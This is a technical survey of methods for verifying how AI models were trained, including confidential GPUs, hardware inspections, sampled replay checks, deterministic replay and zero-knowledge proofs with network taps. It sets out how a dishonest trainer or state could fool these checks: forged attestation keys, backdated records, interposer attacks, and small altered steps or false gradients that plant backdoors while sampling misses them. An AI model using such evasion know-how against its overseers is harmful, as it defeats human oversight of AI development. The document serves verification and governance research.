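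An entrant on a research leaderboard might train on the test questions or misstate its data. Liu and Sharma assume that a dishonest entrant controls the training script, the data pipeline, memory and storage. Many university groups rent their GPUs and cannot attach devices to them. The chip maker has little interest in the ranking unless its own researchers enter. If the code and data are public, nothing needs to stay secret and anyone can repeat some of the training steps. A forged entry wastes other researchers' time, but a failed replication may later expose it. To reduce computation, Liu and Sharma's practical system relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the entrant's machine, and assumes that the entrant cannot copy or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable if the entrant is a student, but it is much riskier if the entrant is a company that employs reverse engineers.

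A laboratory reporting to its own government has far more money, and it can practise attacks on identical servers for months. But Shavit notes that regulators can impose civil and criminal penalties and require companies to keep records. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that software attested by a trusted execution environment may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a major effort to attack the hardware would be hard to hide.

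How hard it is to deceive the verifier depends on the fraud. Baker and colleagues count 529 named contributors to Llama 3, many of whom might notice a false account of the whole run, but a single engineer might be able to steal a signing key. The government can usually require the chip maker to help investigate, but some laboratories design their own chips. Google, for example, trains Gemini on its own TPUs, so the company under examination would also vouch for the hardware. The laboratory will want to keep its weights, data and methods secret from competitors, and perhaps from a regulator whose files could leak. A forgery could let a dangerous model avoid safety requirements, although a suspicious government could still test the model or order a replay check.

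Between rival states, every company involved may be hostile. Baker and colleagues consider a government that makes chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users collude against the verifier. Several computer security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they usually study. An intelligence agency could spend years on the attack and alter chips before they reach the data centre. The state being checked also has to protect its models and military work, and may fear that the inspectors' equipment will spy on it or sabotage its machines. A successful forgery could give one state a lead that the other never closes.

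*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked. The shared centre could run computations on secret data without revealing it. The paper concludes that, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, though some would require major investment in new equipment.

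### What a chip maker could forge

A chip maker can produce false evidence without breaking its own hardware. It could certify a key that was never in a chip, and a forger could use that key just as well as one stolen from a chip. It could also sign firmware that reports false measurements. Baker and colleagues point out that firmware measures itself during secure boot, so malicious firmware might conceal what it does. To rule this out, inspectors may have to cut open sample chips and examine the memory that holds the first firmware to run.

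A government could order a company to do such things. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would remove an iPhone's limits on passcode guesses. Apple contested the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, which left open whether a US court can force a company to sign software against its will. A verifier in another country also has to consider secret orders.

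The maker needs firmware updates to repair flaws but could also use one to introduce a back door. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who distrusts the maker could revoke the maker's key and take over the authority to approve firmware. The trainer would then have to trust the verifier not to abuse that authority.

An attested run on current NVIDIA hardware depends on NVIDIA and on either Intel or AMD. All three companies are American, so a single government could put pressure on both signers, though two companies would be harder to corrupt than one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this dependence on a few vendors a liability for international verification. A Chinese trainer could use chips from Huawei, which Baker and colleagues list among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips. A US verifier would then have to trust Huawei. Shavit's proposal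 takes advantage of the small number of suppliers, which would let inspectors track advanced chips from the factory.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door security risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and American AI experts' claims that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Its announcement gave no technical evidence of a back door, and NVIDIA denied that the chip had one. The dispute was about spying and control rather than forged attestation, but a government that suspects NVIDIA of hiding a remote shutdown function is unlikely to accept NVIDIA's signature as proof that an American laboratory kept to a treaty.

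Recording every chip's public key at the factory can limit the maker's power. Petrie and Aarne propose that each party monitoring production publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them. A key the maker invented later would be missing from the lists. The lists would not stop the maker from secretly copying a genuine chip's private key during production, so the monitors would also have to check how the factory creates keys.

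A zero-knowledge proof avoids these problems, but the verifier must still trust whoever wrote the equations and the checking software. Rival states could reduce this reliance by each writing their own checker from the same public specification, which is practical because verification is fast.

### Signing a false history later

A verifier cannot reliably tell from a quote when it was signed, which makes backdating possible. Suppose a trainer finishes a run in January and extracts a server's signing key in June. The trainer can then write a false history of the January run, with different data or fewer operations, and sign it with the stolen key.

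Public timestamps limit backdating by fixing each record between two moments:

1. The verifier publishes a new random number, for example every hour.
2. The training program includes the latest number in its next record, which shows that the record is no older than the number.
3. The trainer immediately sends the record's hash to a public log, which shows that the record is no newer than the log entry.

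The trainer could still use a key stolen in June to sign a false record, but could not insert that record's hash in January's log. Baker and colleagues suggest making results depend on a value from the verifier and having the trainer share intermediate results more often. In one version of Shavit's design, the chip sends a signed hash of its weights to a server the verifier trusts, and cannot continue until the server acknowledges it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have an auditor sign the end of a stretch of the record before revealing which steps to check, so the trainer cannot rewrite the record to suit those checks.

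A 90-day run with a record every half hour adds only 4,320 hashes to the log, or about 138 kilobytes. Data centres with no outside connection are harder to cover. Shavit would let their chips store the hashes in memory that only the firmware can write to, but until an inspector collects them, the verifier again has to trust the chip. The log's operator could also backdate entries. Rival states could each keep a copy of the log and publish its Merkle root every day, so that later changes would be obvious.

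A trainer could also log several versions of a run and later reveal the most convenient one. To prevent this, the trainer should have to register the run in advance and keep to a single chain of records. Timestamps do not help if the trainer stole the key before the run began, because it can then forge records as it goes. But it would still have to commit to those records before knowing which steps the verifier will ask to replay.

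Proofs need timestamps too. A proof produced in June can show that a computation connects the committed data to the final weights, but not that anyone ran it in January. Commitments logged in January narrow the range of possible dates, provided their cryptography remains secure, which is a safer assumption for hash-based commitments than for Pedersen commitments.

### Three proposals for hostile owners

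Shavit, Baker and colleagues, and Petrie and Aarne all expect some trainers to attack their own hardware, but they differ on how much to rely on the AI chips.

Shavit proposes collecting the evidence on the chips and sending inspectors to check them. At random moments, firmware would save a hash of the weights in a chip's memory, and the trainer would later have to produce a training history that explains the hash. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's attestation, but argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice.

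Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. For a run 13 times larger, 60 inspections a year would be enough. Checking a future stock of 10 million chips worldwide might take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

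Attacks published since 2023 weaken the argument about visible damage. TEE.fail and DDRop both use interposers, which an owner could remove before an inspector arrives. Shavit also suggests tamper-evident packaging, and a seal around the whole server would make an interposer harder to install unnoticed.

Sampling is also much better at finding widespread tampering than a single altered machine. If a trainer has tampered with a share q of its servers and inspectors examine s of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is about:

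1 − (1 − q)ˢ

If 1% of servers have been altered, inspecting 230 servers gives a 90% chance of finding at least one altered server. But a single altered server can be enough to corrupt a run, and inspecting 230 out of 2,048 servers would have only an 11% chance of finding it. Inspections therefore work better against a large hidden run than against a small change to a declared run. Replay checks are more likely to catch small changes of that kind.

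Baker and colleagues prefer not to rely on the trainer's chips alone. They think chips with built-in security features could give the clearest view of what ran, but see severe, unsolved security problems. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. Fixing a design flaw could mean replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each. Their other verification layers therefore include separate monitoring devices that both sides have examined.

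Such devices infer what a chip is doing from the outside, so they could miss a small amount of undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues accept this because they aim to detect activity involving thousands of chips over several months. They also argue that the layers reinforce each other, since defeating the technical layers would involve people who might reveal it. They acknowledge that this protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a company is doing.

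Petrie and Aarne want to add security hardware called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, to AI chips. A small processor would monitor what each chip does and sign statements about it, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the device as a neutral third party between states that cannot agree on a human one. The design would be public, and an attempt to open the enclosure would erase the signing key. To avoid trusting one manufacturer, Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different makers and accepting a result when two agree.

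Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that this would take too long. In June 2026 they estimated that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators, and that agreeing on an open design internationally would add to the delay. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that building the hardware into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, including the time for older chips to become obsolete, so they favoured parts that owners could add to existing machines.

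The enclosure may not be strong enough either. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware, and they think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. But they argue that verification only requires tampering to leave traces, because a state could not secretly tamper with a large number of devices. As with Shavit's inspections, this gives less protection when one altered machine is enough.

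Some versions of flexHEG could also stop a chip from working, for example if its owner fails to install an update every three months. A government worried about remote shutdown would see that as a threat. Petrie and colleagues answer that a group of states could share control over updates, so that no single state could misuse them. States could also agree to a version that verifies claims but cannot disable the chip.

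### Which approach suits each case

| Case | Who can reach the hardware | Favoured approach | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer renting GPUs | The cloud company's staff | Confidential GPUs | They hide data from the host, which a proof produced on the host's machines would not |
| Compute marketplace | An unknown seller | Replay checks for public data, guarded confidential GPUs for secret data | Sellers can forge quotes cheaply, and a proof costs far more than the job |
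| Research leaderboard | Often only an outside cloud company | Replay checks or attested cloud GPUs | Little has to stay secret, and many entrants have no physical access |
| Laboratory and its own government | The laboratory or its cloud company | Confidential GPUs with inspections and replay checks | Legal penalties and possible witnesses make up for some of the hardware's weaknesses |
| Rival states | The state being checked | Zero-knowledge proofs in principle, inspections and jointly examined devices for now | Neither side can rely on the other's chip makers, but proving a whole frontier run is still far too expensive |

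## Can a small trusted component check training done on ordinary GPUs?

Confidential GPUs put the whole training run inside protected hardware, which slows training and requires recent chips. A trainer can instead use ordinary GPUs and add a small trusted component, such as a protected program on the server's CPU. The component records a commitment to every training step and checks a random selection by replaying them. If any check fails, the verifier rejects the run. Most steps are never checked, so the trainer must not know in advance which ones the component will choose.

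### From Slalom to sampled training steps

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) applied this division of labour to inference. An SGX enclave had an untrusted GPU compute the matrix products and checked every result with Freivalds' method. The enclave did the rest of the work, about 1.5% of the total for one image model. Inference ran 6 to 20 times as fast as it did entirely inside the enclave, and for a 50-layer network the chance of a wrong answer from the GPU going undetected was less than 1 in 22 billion.

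Slalom left training as an open problem. Freivalds' method needs whole numbers, and Slalom's simple way of rounding to them doesn't suit training because the weights change too much in size. Slalom also saved time by preparing part of each check in advance from the model's fixed weights, but training changes the weights at every step.

*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) checks a random selection of training steps instead of every step. The enclave chooses the batches and updates the weights, the GPU computes the gradients, and the enclave later recomputes the selected steps. Since a single large false gradient might be enough to plant a backdoor, the enclave also clips gradients to a narrow range. An attacker then has to alter many steps, which makes detection more likely.

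The latest system of this kind, by Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, certifies a privacy method, but its checks would suit other training too. A confidential virtual machine on an AMD CPU holds the official weights, the optimiser state and the source of randomness. Each step works as follows:

1. The GPU computes the gradient for the batch that the virtual machine has specified, and submits it.
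2. Only then does the virtual machine draw a secret random number, which selects the step for checking with probability p.
3. The virtual machine updates its weights without waiting for the check, and the GPU makes the same update to its own copy.
4. If the step was selected, other CPU cores recompute the gradient in the background.

The virtual machine signs a certificate only after every check has passed. If each false gradient is caught independently with probability p and the trainer submits M of them, the probability that none is caught is (1 − p)ᴹ. With p at 10% and 50 false gradients, the chance of catching at least one is 99.5%.

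Fine-tuning small language models this way took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than on the GPU alone. Training entirely inside the virtual machine would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long. At that speed, checking a tenth of one GPU's steps keeps the virtual machine's 64 CPUs busy for most of the run. A frontier server has eight GPUs, so similar CPUs could check little more than 1% of the steps, and probably less because its GPUs are faster.

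*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that makes each check smaller. It divides the model into blocks of layers and records hashes of the data that passes between them, so a trusted execution environment can recompute one block instead of a whole training step. But checking one block won't detect a change made in another.

All these designs depend on the CPU's protection. The Mior attack forged AMD's attestation reports, and a trainer that can do the same could skip the checks and still produce a certificate.

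### The chance of catching an altered step

Suppose a run has T steps, the trainer has altered b of them, and the verifier replays s steps chosen at random. One random choice misses the altered steps with probability 1 − b/T. All s choices miss with probability (1 − b/T)ˢ, so the chance of catching at least one altered step is:

1 − (1 − b/T)ˢ

This formula allows the verifier to pick the same step twice. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also gives the exact formula for picking s different steps, 1 − C(T − b, s)/C(T, s), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The two formulas give nearly the same answer when s is a small share of T.

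For a run of one million steps, the results are:

| Altered steps | Chance that 3,000 replays catch one | Different steps to replay for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 950,000 |
| 10 | 3% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 26% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 300 |

Replay checks are therefore good at exposing a trainer that used different data for much of the run or invented a large part of it, but poor at exposing a few undeclared updates. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) warn in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points can be enough to add a backdoor. Ge and colleagues found that 50 false gradients, less than 1% of the steps in their language-model runs, barely raised a model's scores, but their experiments tested attempts to improve accuracy, not to plant hidden behaviour.

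If the trainer tampers with step 500 and then trains honestly, every later step is computed correctly from the altered weights, so only a replay that includes step 500 will reveal the tampering.

The verifier also needs the training state from just before each chosen step. Ge and colleagues' virtual machine saves that state when it selects the step. An auditor who arrives after training has only the checkpoints the trainer kept. If these are 100 steps apart, the auditor must start from the previous checkpoint and run about 50 steps on average to replay one random step. Replaying 3,000 random steps this way would take about 150,000 steps, or 15% of the run.

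If the checker instead replays 30 whole intervals of 100 steps, which is also 3,000 steps, the chance of catching an altered step depends on how the trainer has distributed them. The chance is 96% if the trainer has scattered 1,000 altered steps over 1,000 different intervals, but only 3% if the trainer has packed them into 10.

Xia and colleagues chose which steps to audit using the loss and update size that the trainer had reported for each step. Their auditor checks unusual steps more often but still draws some from the whole run. This cut auditing time for false learning rates by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. For skipped updates, only 1 in 15 of which looked unusual, the audit took 38% longer than one that chose steps purely at random. A trainer could also avoid extra checks by reporting smooth, false numbers.

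In every version, the trainer must commit to its records before anyone chooses which steps to check. In ReplayAudit's full protocol, the trainer seals its records, and the next value from a public source of random numbers then determines the steps.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma designed their system, Training Witnesses, to make recording and replay cheap enough to leave on throughout a run. The trainer wraps its training step in their software, which exports the step as a fixed program and measures its size, because a trainer could otherwise hide training data inside the code. The software then does the following at each step:

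1. It records a short summary of the weights, called a sketch, together with hashes of the optimiser state and the batch.
2. After the GPU has finished the step, it records a sketch of the new weights and a hash of the new optimiser state.
3. It hashes these records with a secret value to get a random number, which selects about 1% of steps for replay.
4. For a selected step, it restores the old state, runs the exported program again and compares the results. It also compares one randomly chosen weight.

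The records form a hash chain. The software signs each record with a new key derived from the previous one, which it then stops using. The sketch after one step must match the sketch before the next, so an update inserted between two steps breaks the chain. A second, simpler hash of the batch lets a verifier search the record for a particular passage, such as a test question.

The sketch is there because a cryptographic hash of billions of weights at every step would be slow. The software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns, then hashes the smaller result. Take a row with two weights, 5 and 10, and a sketch that multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8:

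0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11

Changing the first weight to 6 gives 11.6, so the change is visible. Changing the weights to 9 and 7 gives 5.4 + 5.6 = 11, which hides the change but requires altering both weights. In general, if the sketch keeps l numbers for each row, a hidden change must alter at least l + 1 weights in any row it touches, so comparing one random weight is more likely to find it.

The chance of detection can still be small. Suppose the sketch keeps one number for every 100 weights, and a trainer makes hidden changes to every row. At least 1% of the weights must then differ. The software replays 1% of steps, and the random weight exposes the change in at least 1% of those replays, so the guaranteed chance of detection is 1 in 10,000 per altered step. A trainer would have to alter about 30,000 steps before the guaranteed chance of catching at least one reached 95%. For a hidden change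 to a single row of a large model, the guaranteed chance is close to zero.

Liu and Sharma's experiments are more encouraging than this bound. They optimised a 100-million-weight model to behave differently but keep the same sketch, and confined the changes to directions that the sketch should miss. The sketch still detected every altered model. They also replaced, added and removed training sequences at rates earlier research found effective for poisoning a model. Replaying 1% of steps caught these attacks almost every time.

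The tests covered models from 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. For the largest, split across two H100s, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. Part of the saving comes from copying the optimiser state to the CPU's memory while the GPU runs the forward pass.

Training Witnesses does not use a protected chip. Its replays run on the trainer's own GPUs, and the program that signs the records relies on white-box cryptography, which scrambles a secret key into the program's code to make the key hard to extract. Attacking a chip may require an interposer, but a trainer can study this program on any computer for as long as it likes. Liu and Sharma had an AI agent running Kimi K3 try to forge a record, and it failed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional audit and do not claim that the program is fully secure. Their mathematical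 proof assumes a stronger link, such as a zkVM, but they measured the speeds with the obfuscated program.

### Why honest replays disagree

Two honest runs of the same step can round differently because small delays in reading memory change the order in which a GPU's threads finish their parts of a sum. Software settings can keep the order the same on one type of GPU, but another type may divide the work differently or round at different points.

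Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in FP16, a 16-bit number format:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020, but an L40S returns 0 because it loses the tiny terms when adding them to the huge ones. Over many steps, such differences grow until two honest runs produce different models.

A verifier can accept small differences, but this also allows false changes of the same size, as with proofs that tolerate errors. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several papers showing that trainers could forge evidence under proof-of-learning, an earlier method that compared saved weights within a tolerance.

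Ge and colleagues keep a tolerance but limit how much a trainer can gain from it. When their virtual machine checks a step, it adds the difference to a running total and stops the run if the total gets too high. If one difference is unusually large, it recomputes the step at higher precision, and it allows only a limited number of these cases. For the GPT-2 models they tested, a trainer has at most a 5% chance of making false changes worth more than 9.5 maximum-size gradients over a whole run without exceeding these limits. A longer run would need higher limits, which would allow more cheating.

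### Making replays exact

Srivastava and colleagues removed the tolerance by recording how the trainer rounded. The trainer computes at higher precision than the model needs, such as FP64 for an FP32 model, and rounds after each layer. This usually erases the differences between GPUs, except when a result is close to the midpoint between two possible values. If the trainer's GPU gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. To prevent this, the trainer logs "down", and the auditor follows the log and also rounds down to 2.

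The trainer must not log every rounding direction. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both would normally round to 2, but an auditor told to round down would get 1. The method therefore ignores the direction when a result is already close to its rounded value.

With these logs, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights when training an image model with 23 million weights and fine-tuning a 117-million-weight GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The auditor needed about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer logged an entry for every layer output because it could not predict which ones would be needed. For GPT-2, the logs took about 20 megabytes per step after compression. For Llama 3.1 405B, with about 60 million values and gradients per token and 1.6 bits per entry, they would take roughly 190 terabytes per step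 before compression. Training at higher precision would also lose much of the speed that frontier trainers get from BF16 and FP8.

The logs leave a little room for cheating, because a trainer that knows the auditor's type of GPU can choose the rounding direction in borderline cases and pick whichever resulting model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is too limited for the trainer to plant a backdoor of its choice, since every candidate model still comes from the declared data and settings.

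The scheme is "optimistic" in that the client accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor repeats the entire run and builds a Merkle tree of its checkpoints. If the root differs from the trainer's, the two sides compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint that differs. With a million checkpoints this takes about 20 comparisons, and a judge then re-runs only one interval. A single honest auditor can catch even one altered step, which random sampling would probably miss. But for a frontier run, that auditor would need a cluster as large as the trainer's.

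Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, avoid logs by fixing the order of every operation. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, so that NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary CPUs all reproduce a step bit for bit. The order of the data and sums does not depend on how many machines are used, so one computer can replay a step that a cluster performed. Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps and invites volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the run. Matrix products run several times slower than usual under this method.

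Hawkeye imitates the GPU's matrix arithmetic on a CPU and leaves the trainer's routines unchanged. Badash and colleagues ran test calculations to work out how NVIDIA's matrix circuits order and round their sums, then reproduced that behavior on a CPU. The results matched exactly in every test. The tests covered three GPU generations, including Hopper but not Blackwell, and the FP16, BF16 and FP8 formats. A CPU-based checker like Ge and colleagues' could use Hawkeye to require exact matches for matrix products instead of allowing a tolerance, although the trainer would still have to keep the order of operations fixed in its software.

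If the trainer and the auditor use the same hardware and software, ordinary deterministic settings may be enough for the auditor to reproduce the training exactly. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 LoRA steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit.

### What the replaying party must see

Xia and colleagues' auditor needs the batch, the training program and the contents of an ordinary checkpoint, plus the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the step count. For Llama 3.1 405B, an optimiser state with two four-byte averages of past gradients per weight would add about 3.2 terabytes to the 810 gigabytes of weights.

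An outside auditor with all this has most of what the trainer wants to protect. A checkpoint from late in the run is almost the finished model, so letting the auditor replay even one late step can reveal it. ReplayAudit assumes that the auditor may inspect the model, checkpoints and batches. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that for closed models, their method works only with auditors whom the trainer trusts with the weights.

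A trusted component on the trainer's premises can process the data and weights without revealing them, because it sends out only hashes and a signature, but the verifier has to trust that component. In Training Witnesses, the verifier needs the initial state and the final weights, but not the training procedure. That works for a research leaderboard with public models, but a frontier developer might refuse to share this information. A zero-knowledge proof of each selected step could in principle hide the weights and data from the verifier too.

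## Can attested network hardware and proofs of sampled steps cover a frontier run?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to check sampled training steps without showing anyone the data or the weights. The trainer re-runs each selected step and uses a zkVM to produce a zero-knowledge proof of parts of it. Hardware on the network records the traffic between servers, which makes it harder to fake a run. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B, but nobody has built the system. The design so far covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and only for models that use all their weights on every token.

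### From commitment to proof

The protocol runs in this order:

1. The trainer publishes a hash that fixes the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. It can also commit to limits, such as a maximum number of operations.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
3. At every later step, the trainer publishes Merkle roots of six sets of values from each layer, including the layer's input and output. The roots go into a hash chain.
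4. Meanwhile, a device on the links between servers hashes the traffic.
5. The auditor signs the end of the chain and only then reveals a secret random number, which it committed to before training. This number determines which steps, layers and entries to check.
6. The trainer loads the weights from just before a selected step and runs the step again on its GPUs.
7. The zkVM checks that the results match the published roots and recomputes the selected entries. If a value travelled between servers, the zkVM also checks that it appears in the right place in the recorded traffic.

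The auditor learns the number of layers and the model's rough size, but not its architecture. Each proof also adds the step's operation count to a public running total and confirms that the total is within the declared limit.

The trainer has to keep enough data to answer a challenge. Checking the optimiser's update requires the optimiser state as well as the weights, which would raise the storage for 100 steps from 81 to about 400 terabytes. At six seconds a step, 100 steps cover only ten minutes of training. The trainer could rebuild older steps from checkpoints, or the auditor could close the record in short windows and choose steps from each before the trainer deletes the data. If the trainer cannot answer a challenge, the auditor rejects the run and does not pick another step.

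### Why the auditor needs a record of the traffic

Suppose a model has two layers on two servers. The first server multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 3 and sends the result, 6, to the second. The trainer publishes roots for all three numbers. A proof can show that 2 × 3 = 6 and that the numbers match the roots, but not that either server handled them.

A trainer could exploit this by declaring a small run and carrying it out on a few spare servers while training a much larger model on its main cluster. Every proof about the small run would still be valid.

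If a recording device is on the main cluster, the number 6 has to appear at the expected position in a message from the first server to the second. The trainer would have to send the declared run's traffic over the recorded links and explain any other traffic on them. The record shows that the result passed between the servers, but not which chip did the multiplication.

### A physical tap or an attested network card

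The auditor could install a network tap, a device that copies traffic without interrupting it. On a fibre-optic link, a passive splitter diverts part of the light to the tap, which removes packet details that vary between runs and hashes the rest. The auditor has to trust that nobody has tampered with the tap or added a cable that bypasses it.

The alternative is a SmartNIC, a programmable network card in the server. Its signed firmware hashes the traffic, and the card attests to that firmware with a built-in key. This could work on existing clusters, but the auditor has to trust the card's maker, as with a confidential GPU. A trainer who stole the card's key could sign a record of fake traffic and then prove that an invented run matched it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept these cards for early use, but want physical taps everywhere in any system meant to withstand a well-funded adversary.

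Current cards may also be too slow. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 can hash only about 10 gigabytes a second, because NVIDIA removed the dedicated SHA-256 circuits that the previous model had. Each GPU's connection in Meta's Llama 3.1 cluster could carry five times as much in each direction. A tap built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, might hash more than 100 gigabytes a second, but no open, formally verified version exists yet.

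A physical tap contains chips too, and rival states may not trust them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests relying on optical splitters instead, because they are simple enough to inspect under a microscope. The verifier's tap hashes the traffic, and a second splitter copies all of the tap's output to the trainer, who recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap is not leaking secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a similar device for traffic entering and leaving a cluster.

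Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not fully settled who controls the tap. In their security analysis, the tap hashes traffic with a secret key that the trainer may share but the auditor does not know, so the auditor cannot test guesses about the traffic. They leave open what happens if the trainer breaks into the tap or colludes with whoever runs it.

They also assume that the tap hashes all the traffic between servers. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya (2026) expects taps inside a data centre to record only random samples at first, because the links are so fast. A value the auditor wants to check might then be missing from the record. Cankaya estimates that such taps would add 0.2% to 1.5% to the cost of a data centre, or $20 million to $150 million for a $10 billion site, although they could serve many runs.

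The recorded bytes also have to be matched to known numbers in the training run. NCCL, NVIDIA's software for communication between GPUs, has no stable public format for its messages. When GPUs add up gradients in a ring, the messages contain partial sums in a layout that depends on NCCL's settings. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a modified NCCL with a fixed format, an extra program that sends the tap a copy in a standard format, or a special mode supplied by NVIDIA. They consider matching the bytes to the numbers the central engineering problem.

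### How the cost estimate works

The zkVM cannot use the usual shortcut for matrix products because floating-point results contain rounding, so it recomputes a random sample of entries. As with replayed steps, k random checks all miss a share f of wrong entries with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. For f = 1% and a miss probability of 10⁻²⁰:

k = ln(10²⁰) / −ln(0.99) = 46.05 / 0.01005 ≈ 4,583

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use 4,605, which comes from rounding −ln(0.99) to 0.01.

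They measure proving work in constraints, the equations that the proof has to satisfy, and estimate that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum takes about 90. Each output entry in one of the model's attention matrices is a sum of 16,384 products, so checking one entry takes about 1.5 million constraints and checking a sample of 4,605 entries takes 6.8 billion. Checking every entry of that matrix product would take 5 × 10¹³. The backward pass adds two more matrix products for each one in the forward pass. With sampling, the total for all 126 layers is about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints per challenged step.

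At an assumed 10⁹ constraints a second on 1,024 GPUs, the proof would take 26,000 seconds, or about seven hours, and cost $14,000. Each multiplication could require from 50 to 150 constraints, so the proof could take roughly four to 12 hours. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed proving speed may be optimistic.

The seven-hour figure assumes a step of 2,048 tokens, while a batch in the real run contained up to 16 million. GPUs process a batch in small portions and add up the gradients, so each weight's final gradient is a sum over the whole batch. By the same method, checking 4,605 final gradients for each of the seven large weight matrices in every layer would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ constraints, or 68 days on 1,024 GPUs. An auditor could instead check one of the roughly 8,000 portions in a batch, but would then probably miss a false gradient in another.

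For a $100 million run, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs:

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Slowdown measured on a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s |
| Hashing values during training | $0.5–1.5 million | Assumes a faster hashing routine than the one tested |
| Opening proof | About $1,000 | Calculation for a small batch |
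| Later challenges | $326,000 | Calculation from the assumed proving speed |
| Storing recent weights | $50,000 a year | Calculation for 81 terabytes |
| Network taps | Not included | |

Most of the 2% to 10% therefore comes from preparing the run for checks, not from the proofs. The largest slowdown, 8.2%, occurred with texts of 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of Llama 3.1 405B's training. The measurements leave out a common way of dividing a model, in which the GPUs in a server share the work of each layer. Making this method repeatable with existing software could add another 6% to 10%, although better software might avoid most of that.

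Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below the 500,000-fold estimate they attribute to Baker and colleagues. That estimate is for proving a whole run, while the new design proves only a tiny sample of the run.

### Small changes that sampling would miss

The miss probability of 10⁻²⁰ applies only if the auditor has selected the right matrix product in the right step and at least 1% of its entries are wrong. The attention product described above has about 34 million entries for 2,048 tokens. If a trainer changed 100 of them, 4,605 checks would have a 1.4% chance of finding one. The trainer could then compute the rest of the step correctly from the false values, so no other entry would be wrong.

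The cost estimate includes only 500 checks of the attention mechanism's output because each takes much more work. Even if 1% of the entries were wrong, there would be about a 0.7% chance that none of those checks would find an error.

To detect tampering, the auditor's sample must also include an altered step. If 1% of steps are altered and the auditor checks 1,000, the chance of missing every altered one is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. A single altered step would almost certainly go undetected, as it would in replay checks. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, more than the estimated overhead of the entire system.

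The $326,000 budget instead pays for 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 checks of one layer in one direction, 100 checks of six consecutive layers, and checks of only ten full steps. If 1% of steps each contained one false matrix product among about 2,600, an auditor who chose targets at random would have about a 17% chance of finding a false product with these checks.

The design is much better at enforcing a limit on total compute, because a trainer has to make large changes to exceed one:

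- If the model is wider than declared, its weights do not fit the committed dimensions, and opening a single committed weight can reveal this.
- If the trainer uses ten times the declared data, nine-tenths of the steps contain undeclared examples, and two random checks have a 99% chance of finding some. For twice the declared data, the auditor needs seven checks.
- If the trainer runs extra steps, the tap records more rounds of communication than the hash chain contains.

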